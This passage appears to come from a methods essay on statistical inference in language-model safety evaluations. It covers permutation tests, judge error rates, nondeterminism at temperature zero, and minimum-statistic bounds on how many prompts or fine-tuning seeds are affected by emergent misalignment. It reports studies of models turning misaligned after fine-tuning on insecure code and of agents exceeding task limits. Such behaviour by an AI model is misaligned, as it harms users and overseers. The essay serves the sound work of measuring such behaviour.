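If the baseline rate is exactly zero, a single verified occurrence shows that the prompt or training run is affected, and no permutation test is needed. If a prompt produces the behaviour in 10% of answers, a sample of twenty answers will include at least one harmful answer 88% of the time, whereas the permutation test detects the same prompt 4% of the time.

A single dangerous answer shows that a prompt or training run is affected only if the baseline rate is zero, either by definition or because the behaviour is impossible under the control condition. Twenty harmless control answers don't establish a zero baseline, since they are compatible with a true rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, GPT-4o fine-tuned on secure code gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time, so one misaligned answer from the version fine-tuned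 on insecure code would not show that its rate was higher.

A fixed baseline above zero needs no control answers either. If a prompt counts as affected when its rate is above 5%, the evaluator can calculate how often a rate of exactly 5% would produce at least as many harmful answers as were observed. Four harmful answers in twenty give a p-value of 0.016, and three give 0.075.

"Verified" means that the evidence does not depend on a fallible judge. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, separates violations that a program can check from those that only an AI judge reports. Because the judge flags too many, the program-checked violations give a lower bound on the violation rate. If a unit is called affected because of a single occurrence, that occurrence should be confirmed by a program or by a person reading the answer.

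### Errors by the judge

The permutation test remains valid if the judge wrongly flags harmless answers at the same rate in both conditions, because the grades are still exchangeable under the null hypothesis, but the test becomes less sensitive. If the judge flags 5% of harmless answers, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of twenty harmless control answers, and the test's chance of detecting a 30% behaviour rate falls from 76% to about 65%.

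Judge errors are more serious when they differ between conditions. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model's answers blunter but no more harmful, and the judge flags 20% of these blunt answers and none of the control answers. The test will then wrongly classify an unaffected prompt as affected 37% of the time. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses blinded tests, which hide from the judge which model wrote each answer. Blinding prevents the judge from using the label, but the style can still affect its verdicts, so a person needs to check some answers from each condition.

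Larsen provides evidence that a judge can be less reliable on one model's answers than on another's. He used prompts where a model gave the same answer five times, character for character, so any difference in the grades had to come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave inconsistent grades for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama 3.1 8B (0.2%) and for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B (5.8%). These rates don't include mistakes that the judge makes every time.

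Missed cases can leave the test with little chance of detecting the behaviour, though they do not cause false alarms. If the judge catches half of the harmful answers, a 30% behaviour rate looks like 15%, and the chance of detecting it drops from 76% to 17%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge for customer-transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and concludes that little can be inferred about the true rate when such a judge flags almost nothing.

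An evaluator who uses a fixed baseline instead of a control condition has no control answers to show how often the judge raises false alarms. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting the baseline. If the judge flags a share TPR of harmful answers and a share FPR of harmless ones, a true rate of α produces a flagged rate of FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 3%, a baseline of 5% becomes a flagged rate of 6.9%, and a baseline of zero becomes 3%. To reject the zero baseline, the evaluator then needs three flagged answers in twenty (a p-value of 0.021), unless somebody reads the flagged answers and confirms that at least one is harmful.

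*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reverses the same relationship to estimate the true rate from the flagged rate. Either way, the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from human-graded answers, and those estimates are uncertain too. A judge with no false alarms on 100 harmless answers could still have an FPR of 3%. The judge's error rates on the prompt under test may also differ from its average error rates.

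### Answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so in principle it gives the same answer to a prompt every time. The behaviour rate for that prompt is then either 0% or 100%, and one answer is enough to tell which. But that answer doesn't show how the model behaves at higher temperatures, where Angell and colleagues found that many requests refused at first eventually produce a harmful answer.

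In practice, answers at temperature zero vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

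The cause was the number of requests the server handled at once, called the batch size. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The batch size affects this order, and occasionally the difference in the total changes which token is most probable. After the engineers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

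This variation is a poor substitute for random sampling, because answers from the same batch may share the same rounding and so not be independent. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt to a small Qwen model gave a different answer in a batch of eight than when it ran alone, but the same answer in batches of 32 and 128. If an evaluator ran all the tested answers in one batch and the control answers in another, the batch could produce a difference that looks like an effect of fine-tuning. For the same reason, a single changed answer at temperature zero is weak evidence of such an effect unless the evaluator has made the calculations deterministic. If they are not deterministic, it is better to sample at the temperature used in deployment, with tested and control requests in random order.

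### The smallest possible p-value

A permutation test cannot give a p-value below one divided by the number of distinct ways to assign the answers to the two conditions. With three answers per condition there are 20 ways, so even three harmful answers against none give a p-value of 0.05. With two answers per condition, the minimum is 0.17. Schreiber and Goldstein's three answers per prompt are therefore enough to test a training run across 240 prompts, but barely enough to test a single prompt.

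*Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes, 2016) adapted the minimum statistic to permutation tests, and the same limit applied to its brain-imaging data. Each person had five scanning runs, and the researchers could swap the two condition labels or leave them alone in each run. Swapping them in all five runs gives the same result as swapping none, which leaves 16 distinct labellings and a minimum p-value of 0.0625. No single person's data could give a p-value of 0.05 or less, so any significant result had to come from combining data across people.

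When there are too many labellings to go through, the number of random reshuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 999 reshuffles, the minimum is 0.001. This matters when an evaluator tests many prompts and wants to name the affected ones with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 1,000 prompts the cut-off is 0.00005, which requires at least 19,999 reshuffles per prompt. With 20 answers per condition and no harmful answers in the control condition, reaching that cut-off also requires twelve harmful answers, compared with five for a single test at 0.05.

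Yes/no grades also make p-values coarse, because many labellings give the same difference and each tie raises the p-value. If both conditions have a true behaviour rate of 5%, the test with 20 answers per condition gives a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, far below the permitted 5%. Allefeld and colleagues note that ties raise p-values in their method too, and suggest a continuous measure. For language models, a harm score on a fine scale would reduce the number of ties, but it would only help if the judge's finer distinctions are meaningful.

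## Combining units through the smallest effect

An evaluator who has one p-value for each tested prompt or training run needs a way to combine them into a claim about the population. Neuroscientists often made such claims by averaging an effect over people and testing whether the average was above chance. Allefeld and colleagues argue that, for many measures, this test supports a much weaker claim than researchers drew from it. They propose using the smallest effect in the sample, the minimum statistic, to set a lower bound on prevalence.

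### Averages of effects that cannot be negative

Their argument concerns experiments in which a program called a classifier predicts from a person's brain activity which of two kinds of image the person is looking at. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Researchers typically measured the classifier's accuracy for each person, used a t-test to check whether the average was above 50%, and took a significant result as evidence that the effect was typical of people in general.

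This reading is reasonable for effects that can go in either direction. For example, an image may raise activity in one part of the brain in some people and lower it in others. If these changes follow a bell curve across the population, an average above zero means more than half of people show an increase.

A person's true accuracy, however, cannot be below 50%, because brain activity can't carry negative information about the image. (A measured accuracy of 45% can only come from noise or a flaw in the experiment.) The population average is therefore 50% only if every person is at 50%. A t-test that rejects an average of 50% rejects only the global null, the hypothesis that nobody is affected, so the people who are affected could be a small minority.

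Allefeld and colleagues simulated experiments with 17 people each to see whether this matters in practice, where measured accuracies do fall below 50%. When nobody had an effect, the t-test on accuracies was significant 5.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. They then let the change in brain activity vary from person to person around an average of zero. A t-test on the changes themselves was still significant the intended 5% of the time, but the t-test on accuracies was significant more often as the variation between people increased. In another simulation, a fraction of the people had an effect of fixed size and the rest had none. When the effect was strong, the t-test on accuracies was likely to be significant even if that fraction was small.

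The argument also applies to behaviour rates, which cannot fall below zero. Suppose an evaluator tests 17 prompts against a baseline of zero, and three always produce the behaviour while the other fourteen never do. The average rate is 18%, which is significantly above zero in a t-test (p = 0.04), even though most prompts are unaffected. Measures of whether answers have changed at all, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence that Rauba and colleagues used, have the same problem, because the true divergence between two distributions cannot be negative.

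The difference between a fine-tuned model and its control can be negative, because the fine-tuned model can misbehave less, as Schreiber and Goldstein found on one seed of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. An average difference of zero then no longer implies that every unit is unaffected, so a significant average rules out more than the global null. It still doesn't show that most units are affected, because a few large increases can outweigh many small decreases.

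### The origin of the method in tests of agreement

In *Multisubject fMRI Studies and Conjunction Analyses* (1999), Price, Friston and colleagues developed the approach that Allefeld and colleagues later adapted. Pooling the scans of everyone in a study gave brain researchers a sensitive test, but its conclusions applied only to the people scanned. Treating those people as a random sample supported conclusions about the population but made effects harder to detect. Price and colleagues instead tested each person separately and looked for effects that everyone showed. If all N randomly chosen people show an effect, the effect is unlikely to be rare, and this gives a lower bound on how common it is.

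Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005) point out in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic* that widely used software compared the minimum statistic with the global null. A significant result therefore showed only that at least one of the tested effects was real, but their survey of published work found that researchers very often took it to mean that all of them were.

The two claims require very different evidence. To claim that three effects are all real, a researcher needs each of the three p-values to be at most 0.05. To reject the global null with three independent tests, it is enough that the largest p-value is at most 0.368, the cube root of 0.05. *Functionally aberrant electrophysiological cortical connectivities in first episode medication-naive schizophrenics* describes the 0.368 rule as a way to find differences common to three groups of patients, which is the interpretation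 that Nichols and colleagues warn against. (The results it reports had to meet much stricter cut-offs.)

In *Conjunction revisited*, Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005) accepted the criticism but argued that researchers seldom need to show that every effect is real. They proposed testing whether more than a chosen number of the effects are real, a claim statisticians call a partial conjunction. A partial conjunction concerns only the units in the study, whereas a prevalence claim extends to the population they came from.

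### Deriving the lower bound

Let m be the smallest effect among N tested units, and let p(m) be the probability that an unaffected unit shows an effect of at least m by chance. If all units have the same null distribution, p(m) is the largest of the N unit p-values. The derivation assumes that the evaluator drew the units independently from the population.

Under the global null, every unit must have reached m by chance. Because the units are independent, the probability of this is

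p(m)^N.

With ten prompts and a largest p-value of 0.5, for example, the p-value for the global null is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. The evaluator can reject the global null even though the weakest prompt alone provides no evidence of an effect.

Now suppose that a fraction γ of the population is affected. A randomly drawn unit can reach m in two ways. It can be unaffected, with probability 1 − γ, and reach m by chance, with probability p(m). Or it can be affected, with probability γ, and reach m with some probability s, which is the sensitivity of the test at that cut-off. The probability that all N units reach m is therefore

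[(1 − γ) × p(m) + γ × s]^N.

The evaluator doesn't know s, because it depends on how strong the effect is in affected units. But s is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Replacing it with 1 gives

[(1 − γ) × p(m) + γ]^N,

which is at least as large as the true probability. It also grows with γ, so among all the prevalences allowed by the prevalence null (γ ≤ γ0), it is largest at γ0. The p-value for the prevalence null is therefore

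[(1 − γ0) × p(m) + γ0]^N.

This may overstate the true probability but never understates it, so the evaluator may miss a real result but will not make false claims more often than intended. The method needs no assumption about how strong the effect is or how much it varies between affected units. A 2001 report from FMRIB, a brain-imaging centre in Oxford, likewise explains the 1999 method as setting an unknown sensitivity to 1 to get a lower bound.

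Treating affected units as certain to reach m works because the minimum depends on every unit. Any unaffected units in the sample must also reach m, which they can do only by chance. The same assumption would not work for an average, because one affected unit with a large effect can raise it on its own. Even if only 10% of the population is affected, a random sample of ten contains at least one affected unit 65% of the time. An evaluator who used the average and allowed for effects of any size could not rule out a prevalence this low.

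Instead of testing one threshold, the evaluator can look for the largest γ0 that the data reject. Setting the p-value equal to the significance level α and solving for γ0 gives

γ0 = (α^(1/N) − p(m)) / (1 − p(m)).

If γ0 is negative, the evaluator can't reject even the global null. Otherwise, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence (for α = 0.05) that the prevalence is above γ0. With ten prompts and a largest p-value of 0.02, γ0 is (0.741 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.74.

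An evaluator who prefers a fixed threshold has to justify it. Friston, Holmes and Worsley (1999), in *How Many Subjects Constitute a Study?*, distinguish claims about what is typical of a population from claims about its average. Allefeld and colleagues propose calling an effect typical if it occurs in more than half of the population, which corresponds to γ0 = 0.5. That threshold suits research on how brains normally work, but a behaviour that could cause serious harm may matter at a far lower prevalence.

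### The ceiling set by the number of units

Even if every unit p-value were zero, the bound could not exceed α^(1/N). If the prevalence were at this ceiling, all N units in a random sample would be affected 5% of the time. The table gives the ceiling for several sample sizes, along with the bound for two less extreme results.

| Units tested | Ceiling | Bound if the largest p-value is 0.05 | Bound if the largest p-value is 0.30 |
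| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | none |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Showing that a majority of the population is affected requires at least five units. Showing that more than 90% is affected requires 29, and more than 99% requires 299. No finite sample can show that every unit is affected. In FMRIB's example, each person tested has a p-value of at most 0.001, and the claim is that at least 80% of the population shows an effect. By the formula above, this claim requires 14 people.

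Larger samples also make weak results from single units more useful. A p-value of 0.30 is weak evidence about one prompt, but if all twenty prompts in a sample have p-values of 0.30 or less, the lower bound on the fraction affected is 0.80. Twenty unaffected prompts would almost never all have p-values that small.

### One prompt with no harmful answers

The method works well when nearly every unit is affected. Suppose an evaluator draws 20 answers per condition for each of ten prompts, the control answers are all harmless, and every prompt has a true behaviour rate of 30%. The chance that each prompt produces at least three harmful answers is about 70%. Three harmful answers give a p-value of 0.12, which is not significant for a single prompt. But if 0.12 is the largest of the ten p-values, the lower bound on the fraction of affected prompts is 0.71.

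If one of the ten prompts is unaffected and produces no harmful answers, the evaluator gets no bound. Every way of relabelling this prompt's answers gives the same difference of zero, so its p-value is 1. Then p(m)^N is also 1, whatever the results for the other nine prompts, and the evaluator can't even reject the global null. This is odd, because nine clearly affected prompts leave no real doubt that the dangerous behaviour occurs.

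If 90% of prompts are affected, a random sample of ten contains only affected prompts 35% of the time. If 50% are affected, this happens in about one sample in a thousand. When grades are yes/no and the behaviour never occurs on unaffected prompts, the method is therefore useful only for behaviours that occur on almost every prompt.

Finer scores reduce this problem, because an unaffected unit's p-value is then roughly equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the prevalence is 90%, a sample of twenty units contains two unaffected units on average. The larger of their two p-values has a median of 0.71, which would still give a bound of 0.53. At a prevalence of 50%, about ten units are unaffected, and the largest of their p-values will usually be above 0.86, the highest value that permits any bound.

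### Combined permutations

Allefeld and colleagues' contribution was to calculate these p-values by permutation, without assuming a particular distribution for the data. Applied to language models, their procedure has five steps:

1. For each unit, compute the effect with the true condition labels and again with each available relabelling.
2. Find the smallest true effect across units. This is m.
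3. Pick one relabelling at random for each unit and find the smallest of the resulting effects. Repeat this many times, including the combination in which every unit keeps its true labels.
4. Calculate the share of combinations whose smallest effect is at least m. This is the p-value for the global null.
5. Take the Nth root of this p-value to obtain p(m), and insert it into the formula for the prevalence null or the lower bound.

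They applied the procedure to data from 12 people who viewed images from several categories during brain scans. With 16 relabellings per person, there were 2.8 × 10^14 possible combinations, of which they sampled 10 million. They tested whether activity in each small region of the scanned part of the brain revealed the image's category. After correcting for the number of regions, they rejected the global null in about 27% of them. In about half of these, the lower bound reached 0.701, the highest value the analysis allowed. The t-test on average accuracy was significant in only about 14% of the regions, so in these data the new method found more effects and supported a stronger claim about each.

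The highest attainable bound depended on the number of combinations sampled as well as the number of people. With 12 people, the ceiling α^(1/N) is 0.779. But a sample of 10 million combinations cannot give a global-null p-value below one in 10 million, whose twelfth root is 0.26. With p(m) at 0.26, the highest attainable bound falls to 0.701. If the researchers had been able to evaluate every combination, p(m) could have been as low as 1/16, and the highest attainable bound would have been 0.764.

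An evaluator who tests only one behaviour can avoid this loss by computing each unit's p-value exactly, for instance with Fisher's test, and putting the largest one directly into the formula. This also works when prompts have different numbers of answers or different control rates, which make the same effect stronger evidence for one prompt than for another. Combined permutations are more useful when an evaluator tests many behaviours together.

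### Testing many behaviours

An evaluator who checks eight behaviours has eight chances of a false alarm. Allefeld and colleagues faced the same problem with thousands of locations in the brain. Their correction uses the combinations from step 3. For each combination, the evaluator finds the smallest effect across units separately for every behaviour and keeps the largest of these values. The share of combinations in which this value is at least m is the corrected p-value for the global null, written p*. Using the same relabelling for all behaviours of a unit preserves any correlation between them. (The behaviours should be on comparable scales, or the one with the most variable scores will dominate.)

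The corrected p-value for the prevalence null is

p* + (1 − p*) × [(1 − γ0) × p(m) + γ0]^N.

The first term is the probability that chance alone produces such a result for some behaviour. The rest covers the case where it does not, but the tested units happen to include unusually many affected ones. To find the lower bound, the evaluator replaces α in the earlier formula with (α − p*)/(1 − p*). The effect is usually small. If p* is 0.01, α falls from 0.05 to 0.040, and the ceiling for ten units falls from 0.74 to 0.73. In a note added after publication, Allefeld and colleagues say the correction is slightly stricter than necessary, which leaves the test valid.

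However, the correction assumes that only a few of the tested locations have a real effect in part of the population and that the rest have none. This was plausible for studies of specialised brain areas, but Allefeld and colleagues questioned it because they found an effect in the majority of people across so much of the brain. For language models, the equivalent assumption is that fine-tuning affects only a few of the tested behaviours. This is hard to defend for emergent misalignment, which can change many behaviours at once.

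The number of affected behaviours matters because each one gives the evaluator another chance to draw an unrepresentative sample. Suppose eight behaviours each occur in half of all training runs, independently of one another, and an evaluator tests five runs. The probability that all five runs show a given behaviour is 3%. The probability that this happens for at least one of the eight behaviours is 22%, in which case the evaluator would wrongly conclude that a majority of runs show that behaviour. The correction above allows for such a coincidence in only one behaviour.

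A Bonferroni correction does not need the assumption, because it keeps the probability of any false claim at or below 5% however many behaviours are affected. With eight behaviours, it lowers the ceiling for ten units from 0.74 to 0.60. That loss is probably worth accepting for a few behaviours that may well change together.

### Training runs as units in AI research

The minimum statistic comes from brain imaging, and no published evaluation of an AI model appears to have used it to bound prevalence. The mathematics does not restrict it to brain data. Allefeld's *Permutation-based prevalence inference using the minimum statistic*, the documentation for a software implementation, notes that the method applies equally well to other measures. The software's main function reads image files, but an evaluator can call its core function directly on other data.

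Some AI researchers treat the training run as the unit but make other kinds of claim. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives each reinforcement-learning run a single misalignment score and uses exact permutation tests to compare the average scores of groups of four or five runs. Some comparisons reach p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with so few runs. The tests do not bound the fraction of further runs that would be affected.

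*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) comes closer to a prevalence claim, because it tests whether the fraction of runs in which misalignment changes in a given direction differs from 50%. For one training method applied to a model with emergent misalignment, misalignment changed in the same direction in 19 of 20 runs (p = 4.0 × 10⁻⁵). The test counts the runs in each direction, so one run in the opposite direction has limited influence on the result.

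### Two seeds per model

Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment consistent in 2 of their 12 open models, which were significantly misaligned on both training seeds. The same two still qualify after a correction for the number of tests. They write that six models never showed the effect, but they list seven in their main table. The difference is Llama-3.1-8B, which has a result for only one seed (p = 0.853) and which they count only in the table. Of the 11 models with results for both seeds, 2 (18%) are therefore consistent.

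Two seeds can establish little about further training runs of the same model, as the minimum statistic shows. Schreiber and Goldstein report two-sided p-values, which count differences in either direction. The table below converts them to one-sided values for the hypothesis that the insecure version is more misaligned, then uses the larger of each model's two values to calculate the lower bound on the fraction of seeds affected.

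| Model | Seeds with significant misalignment | Larger one-sided p-value | Lower bound on γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 of 2 | below 0.001 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 of 2 | below 0.001 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1 of 2 | 0.026 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 1 of 2 | 0.096 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1 of 2 | 0.103 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0 of 2 | 0.188 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 of 2 | 0.194 | 0.04 |
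| Four other models | 0 of 2 | above 0.22 | none |

For the two consistent models, an evaluator can claim at most that more than 22% of seeds would be affected. "Consistent" therefore accurately describes the two runs, but it doesn't show that most retrained copies would be misaligned. Llama-3.1-70B, which Schreiber and Goldstein call inconsistent, has almost the same bound (0.20). The two models with a bound of 0.04 had no significant result on either seed, but each model's two weak results together are just enough to reject the global null. These rejections could easily be false alarms, because the table isn't corrected for testing 11 models.

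These bounds also depend on what counts as an affected seed. Two fine-tuned models are unlikely to have exactly the same true level of misalignment, so even if the insecure code has no systematic effect, the insecure version would be worse for about half of the seeds. If any true difference above zero counts, chance variation between training runs would produce a prevalence of about 50%. Showing a higher prevalence than that would take a bound above 0.5, which requires at least five seeds. With fewer seeds, the evaluator would have to require a larger gap between the two versions before counting a seed as affected.

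Schreiber and Goldstein found a more widespread effect when they fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became significantly more misaligned on their benchmark. If these were random draws from a population of models, the lower bound on the fraction affected would be about 0.77. But the researchers chose the models, and several belong to the same families, so the result doesn't support a claim about models in general.

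### Six seeds and one dissenting result

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with six seeds and obtains a p-value of at most 0.01 for each. The ceiling for six units is 0.607, and the lower bound is (0.607 − 0.01)/0.99, or 0.60. The developer can claim that more than 60% of seeds would produce an affected model.

If one seed has a p-value of 0.6 instead, the bound drops to (0.607 − 0.6)/0.4, or about 0.02. The formula uses only the largest p-value, so six seeds with p-values of 0.6 would give the same bound, although they would be far weaker evidence. FMRIB's report notes a related weakness in the 1999 method, which is very sensitive to people whose brain activity appears in an unusual place. It suggests requiring an effect in a given proportion of people instead of in all of them.

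Leaving out the sixth seed would raise the bound to 0.54, but the 5% error rate holds only if the developer decides which seeds to include before seeing the results. More seeds would help if affected runs are common. With twenty seeds, even a largest p-value of 0.6 would give a bound of 0.65. Methods that count affected seeds make better use of the five strong results.

Both 0.60 and 0.02 are lower bounds on the prevalence. Allefeld and colleagues state that their method cannot estimate the prevalence itself. With the bound of 0.60, the prevalence could be 65% or 100%. In the second case, the sixth seed may be unaffected, or the test may have missed a real effect in it. The method also gives no upper bound, so a lower bound of 0.02 is compatible with a behaviour that occurs in every training run.

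## Whether the inference holds when prompts or seeds are not exchangeable

A model may behave very differently on two prompts, and ten fine-tuned models may share a flaw because they all started from the same checkpoint. Both look like failures of exchangeability, but only the shared flaw threatens a lower bound based on the smallest effect. That bound rests on three assumptions:

- If a unit is unaffected, its answers are exchangeable between the tested and control conditions.
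- The units are independent of one another.
- The evaluator drew the units from the population that the claim is about.

None of these requires the prompts to resemble one another, but they do exclude some common ways of collecting data. The remedies have different drawbacks.

### Prompts that behave differently

Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, gave several models a scenario that tempts them to trade on inside information. Superficial changes to the prompt raised the rate at which three of the models broke the law from 0% to between 70% and 88%, so answers to two such wordings are not exchangeable.

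Differences in violation rate between wordings don't matter for the unit-level test, because the evaluator reshuffles labels only among answers to the same wording. If fine-tuning has no effect on a wording, its tested and control answers come from the same distribution, whether that distribution contains 2% violations or 80%. Each wording therefore gets a valid p-value. If the evaluator draws wordings at random, each has a probability γ of being affected by fine-tuning. The derivation of the bound assumes nothing else about how wordings differ.

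Dowding and Haufe (2017), in *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics*, describe the same structure in experiments on people. Repeated measurements of one person can share a distribution, but the distribution differs between people, so a standard test on the pooled measurements gives wrong results.

Exchangeability within a unit can still fail if the answers influence one another. Suppose an evaluator collects 20 tested answers in one long conversation and 20 control answers in another. Under either condition, a conversation has a 30% chance of turning bad, in which case all its answers are harmful. There is a 21% chance that only the tested conversation turns bad. The permutation test would then compare 20 harmful answers with none and give a p-value of 7 × 10⁻¹², even though the two conditions are identical.

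### Ten fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint

The derivation of the lower bound multiplies the probabilities of the N units, which requires independence and not just exchangeability.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes one pretrained checkpoint with ten different seeds, and the dangerous behaviour depends wholly on the checkpoint. Suppose also that half of the checkpoints the developer's pretraining could have produced are affected, so the true prevalence over the whole pipeline, from pretraining to fine-tuning, is 50%. If the developer's checkpoint is affected, all ten runs are affected, and with strong effects the lower bound on prevalence is 0.74. The developer therefore claims that more than 74% of runs are affected, which is false for the whole pipeline. This happens half the time, but the method is supposed to limit such errors to 5%.

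Less extreme dependence can also be harmful. The table shows three ways checkpoints could differ while the overall prevalence stays at 50%.

| Prevalence among reruns from a given checkpoint | Chance that all ten runs are affected |
| --- | --- |
| 50% for every checkpoint | 0.1% |
| Spread evenly between 0% and 100% | 9% |
| 100% for half the checkpoints, 0% for the rest | 50% |

Any variation between checkpoints makes the chance higher than it would be for independent runs, because when fractions differ, the average of their tenth powers is greater than the tenth power of their average.

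The same ten runs do support a claim about reruns from the checkpoint the developer used. Once the checkpoint is fixed, new seeds are independent draws from the runs it can produce. If the checkpoint is affected, the prevalence among those runs is 100%, so the claim of "more than 74%" is true. If it is unaffected, the ten p-values are independent and reflect only chance, so the usual 5% limit on false claims applies.

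Ten runs from a single checkpoint can also support the weaker claim that the behaviour occurs somewhere in the pipeline. If the pipeline never produced an affected run, no checkpoint could produce one, and the developer would reject the global null at most 5% of the time. However, the ten runs can't show how common the behaviour is across the pipeline.

Dependence is a problem when units tend to be affected together, but some other kinds do no harm. Suppose an evaluator draws ten prompts without replacement from a list of 100, of which 74 are affected. The draws are exchangeable but not independent, because each affected prompt drawn leaves fewer for later draws. The chance of drawing ten affected prompts is 4.2%, slightly less than the 4.9% for independent draws, so the bound remains valid.

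### How much behaviour depends on the checkpoint

The evidence suggests that fine-tuned models inherit some behaviours from their checkpoint to a considerable degree. Sellam and colleagues took their 25 copies of BERT and fine-tuned five models from each to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy hardly varied with the pretraining seed, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points. But gender bias, measured as the correlation between the models' bias for each occupation and that occupation's gender statistics, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. Some of this variation came from fine-tuning, but the pretraining seed also contributed a lot. Five models fine-tuned from one copy of BERT would therefore be a poor guide to the bias of models fine-tuned from another.

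This qualifies the earlier finding that, on ordinary language tasks, the pretraining seed matters less than the fine-tuning seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* also cites work in which models' cognitive biases depended more on the base model than on the instruction-tuning data.

Emergent misalignment seems to depend heavily on the starting model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, fine-tuning on insecure code produces emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for coding. That rule may be too strict, since Schreiber and Goldstein found a significant effect on one seed of Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose model. But if it is even roughly right, results from ten seeds of a coding model are weak evidence about general-purpose models from the same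 family.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, split one partly trained checkpoint into six branches and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as mathematics, filtered web pages or text about safety. This stage was only 0.1% to 1% as long as the pretraining before it. They conclude that this extra training affects how a model responds to later alignment training, and that similar behaviour after instruction training is not enough to treat two checkpoints as interchangeable. The protective effect of the safety text depended on using it last rather than earlier in pretraining.

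Harmfulness can also vary with the fine-tuning seed. In the five-seed experiment of *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the spread was widest for a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained for four passes through the Dolly dataset. Its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. All five scores were well above the original model's, so a developer who counted any substantial increase as an effect would find all five seeds affected. If the tests left no doubt about any of them, the lower bound on the fraction of affected reruns from that checkpoint would be 0.55.

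### One set of control answers for every seed

If an evaluator compares ten fine-tuned models with a single set of answers from the original model, and those answers happen to be unusually harmless, all ten fine-tuned models will look worse than they are.

Suppose fine-tuning has no effect, and the evaluator collects equal numbers of answers from the original model and from each of the ten fine-tuned models, graded on a fine scale. The eleven averages are then equivalent, so the original model's average has a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being the lowest. Whenever it is, every fine-tuned model has a p-value of 0.5 or less, because a positive difference between groups of equal size is always in the upper half of the reshuffled differences. Ten such p-values give a lower bound of at least 0.48, so the evaluator would claim that at least 48% of seeds are affected when none is. If each seed had its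 own control answers, the chance of all ten p-values being 0.5 or less would be 0.1%.

Sharing controls also invalidates the test of the global null, which remains valid when seeds share only a checkpoint. If ten unaffected seeds share one control sample, the same size as each seed's own sample, and the averages are normally distributed, the evaluator rejects the global null about 30% of the time instead of 5%.

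The correlation between any two seeds' results depends on the ratio of tested to control answers, so collecting proportionally more answers from every model doesn't reduce it. When each seed has as many answers as the shared control, the correlation is 0.5, whether there are 20 answers per model or 20,000. With 20 answers per seed and 200 shared control answers, the correlation falls to 0.09, but the evaluator still wrongly rejects the global null about 9% of the time.

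The EMERGE benchmark uses both shared and separate baselines. Domingues and colleagues compared the behaviour of each model's thirteen fine-tuned versions with that of the model before fine-tuning, so these comparisons share a baseline. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, they also trained a separate control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. Comparisons with these controls avoid the dependence caused by shared baseline answers, though the models still share a starting checkpoint.

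Domingues and colleagues trained each control with the same seed as its harmful counterpart, and conclude that training randomness cannot explain a difference between the two. That conclusion is too strong. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites research in which runs diverged even with every seed fixed, because of small calculation differences or a tiny disturbance early in training. Using the same seed removes some sources of variation, but the two runs can still differ in more than their data.

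### When chance affects some units more than others

Allefeld and colleagues' formula for the prevalence null assumes that chance produces an effect of a given size equally often in all unaffected units. When this is false, the formula can give results that are too optimistic.

Suppose the evaluator measures the effect with a divergence like the one Rauba and colleagues used. Estimated divergences are above zero even when nothing has changed, and they tend to be larger when there are fewer answers. The evaluator tests two prompts, one with many answers and one with few, and the smaller of the two divergences is m. If neither prompt is affected, a divergence of at least m occurs with probability 0.01 for the prompt with many answers and 0.81 for the one with few.

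The p-value for the global null is the product of these probabilities, 0.0081, which is correct. To test the prevalence null, the formula then takes the square root of 0.0081. The result, 0.09, is the geometric mean of the two probabilities. With γ0 = 0.5, the formula gives

(0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5)² = 0.545² = 0.30.

But each prompt should enter the calculation with its own probability. If both are equally likely to be affected, the correct upper bound on the probability is

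(0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5) × (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5) = 0.505 × 0.905 = 0.46.

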